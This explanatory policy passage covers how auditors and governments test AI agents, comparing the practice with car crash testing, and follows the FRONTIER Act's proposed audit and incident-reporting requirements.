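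Neither auditors nor government testers have a settled method for testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. To catch the mistake, an auditor or government tester has to read every step, not only the final result.

The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers test their cars too, but buyers don't have to rely on those tests. Unlike crash data, some details of an AI test could help an attacker, so a government has to withhold more. It could still publish which models it tested, for which risks and for how long.

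Congress may make some of these checks compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, includes internal risk management and independent evaluation by third parties. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Until such a law passes, a company that hasn't hired its auditor by 31 December will have broken only a public promise, because the accord has no legal terms.
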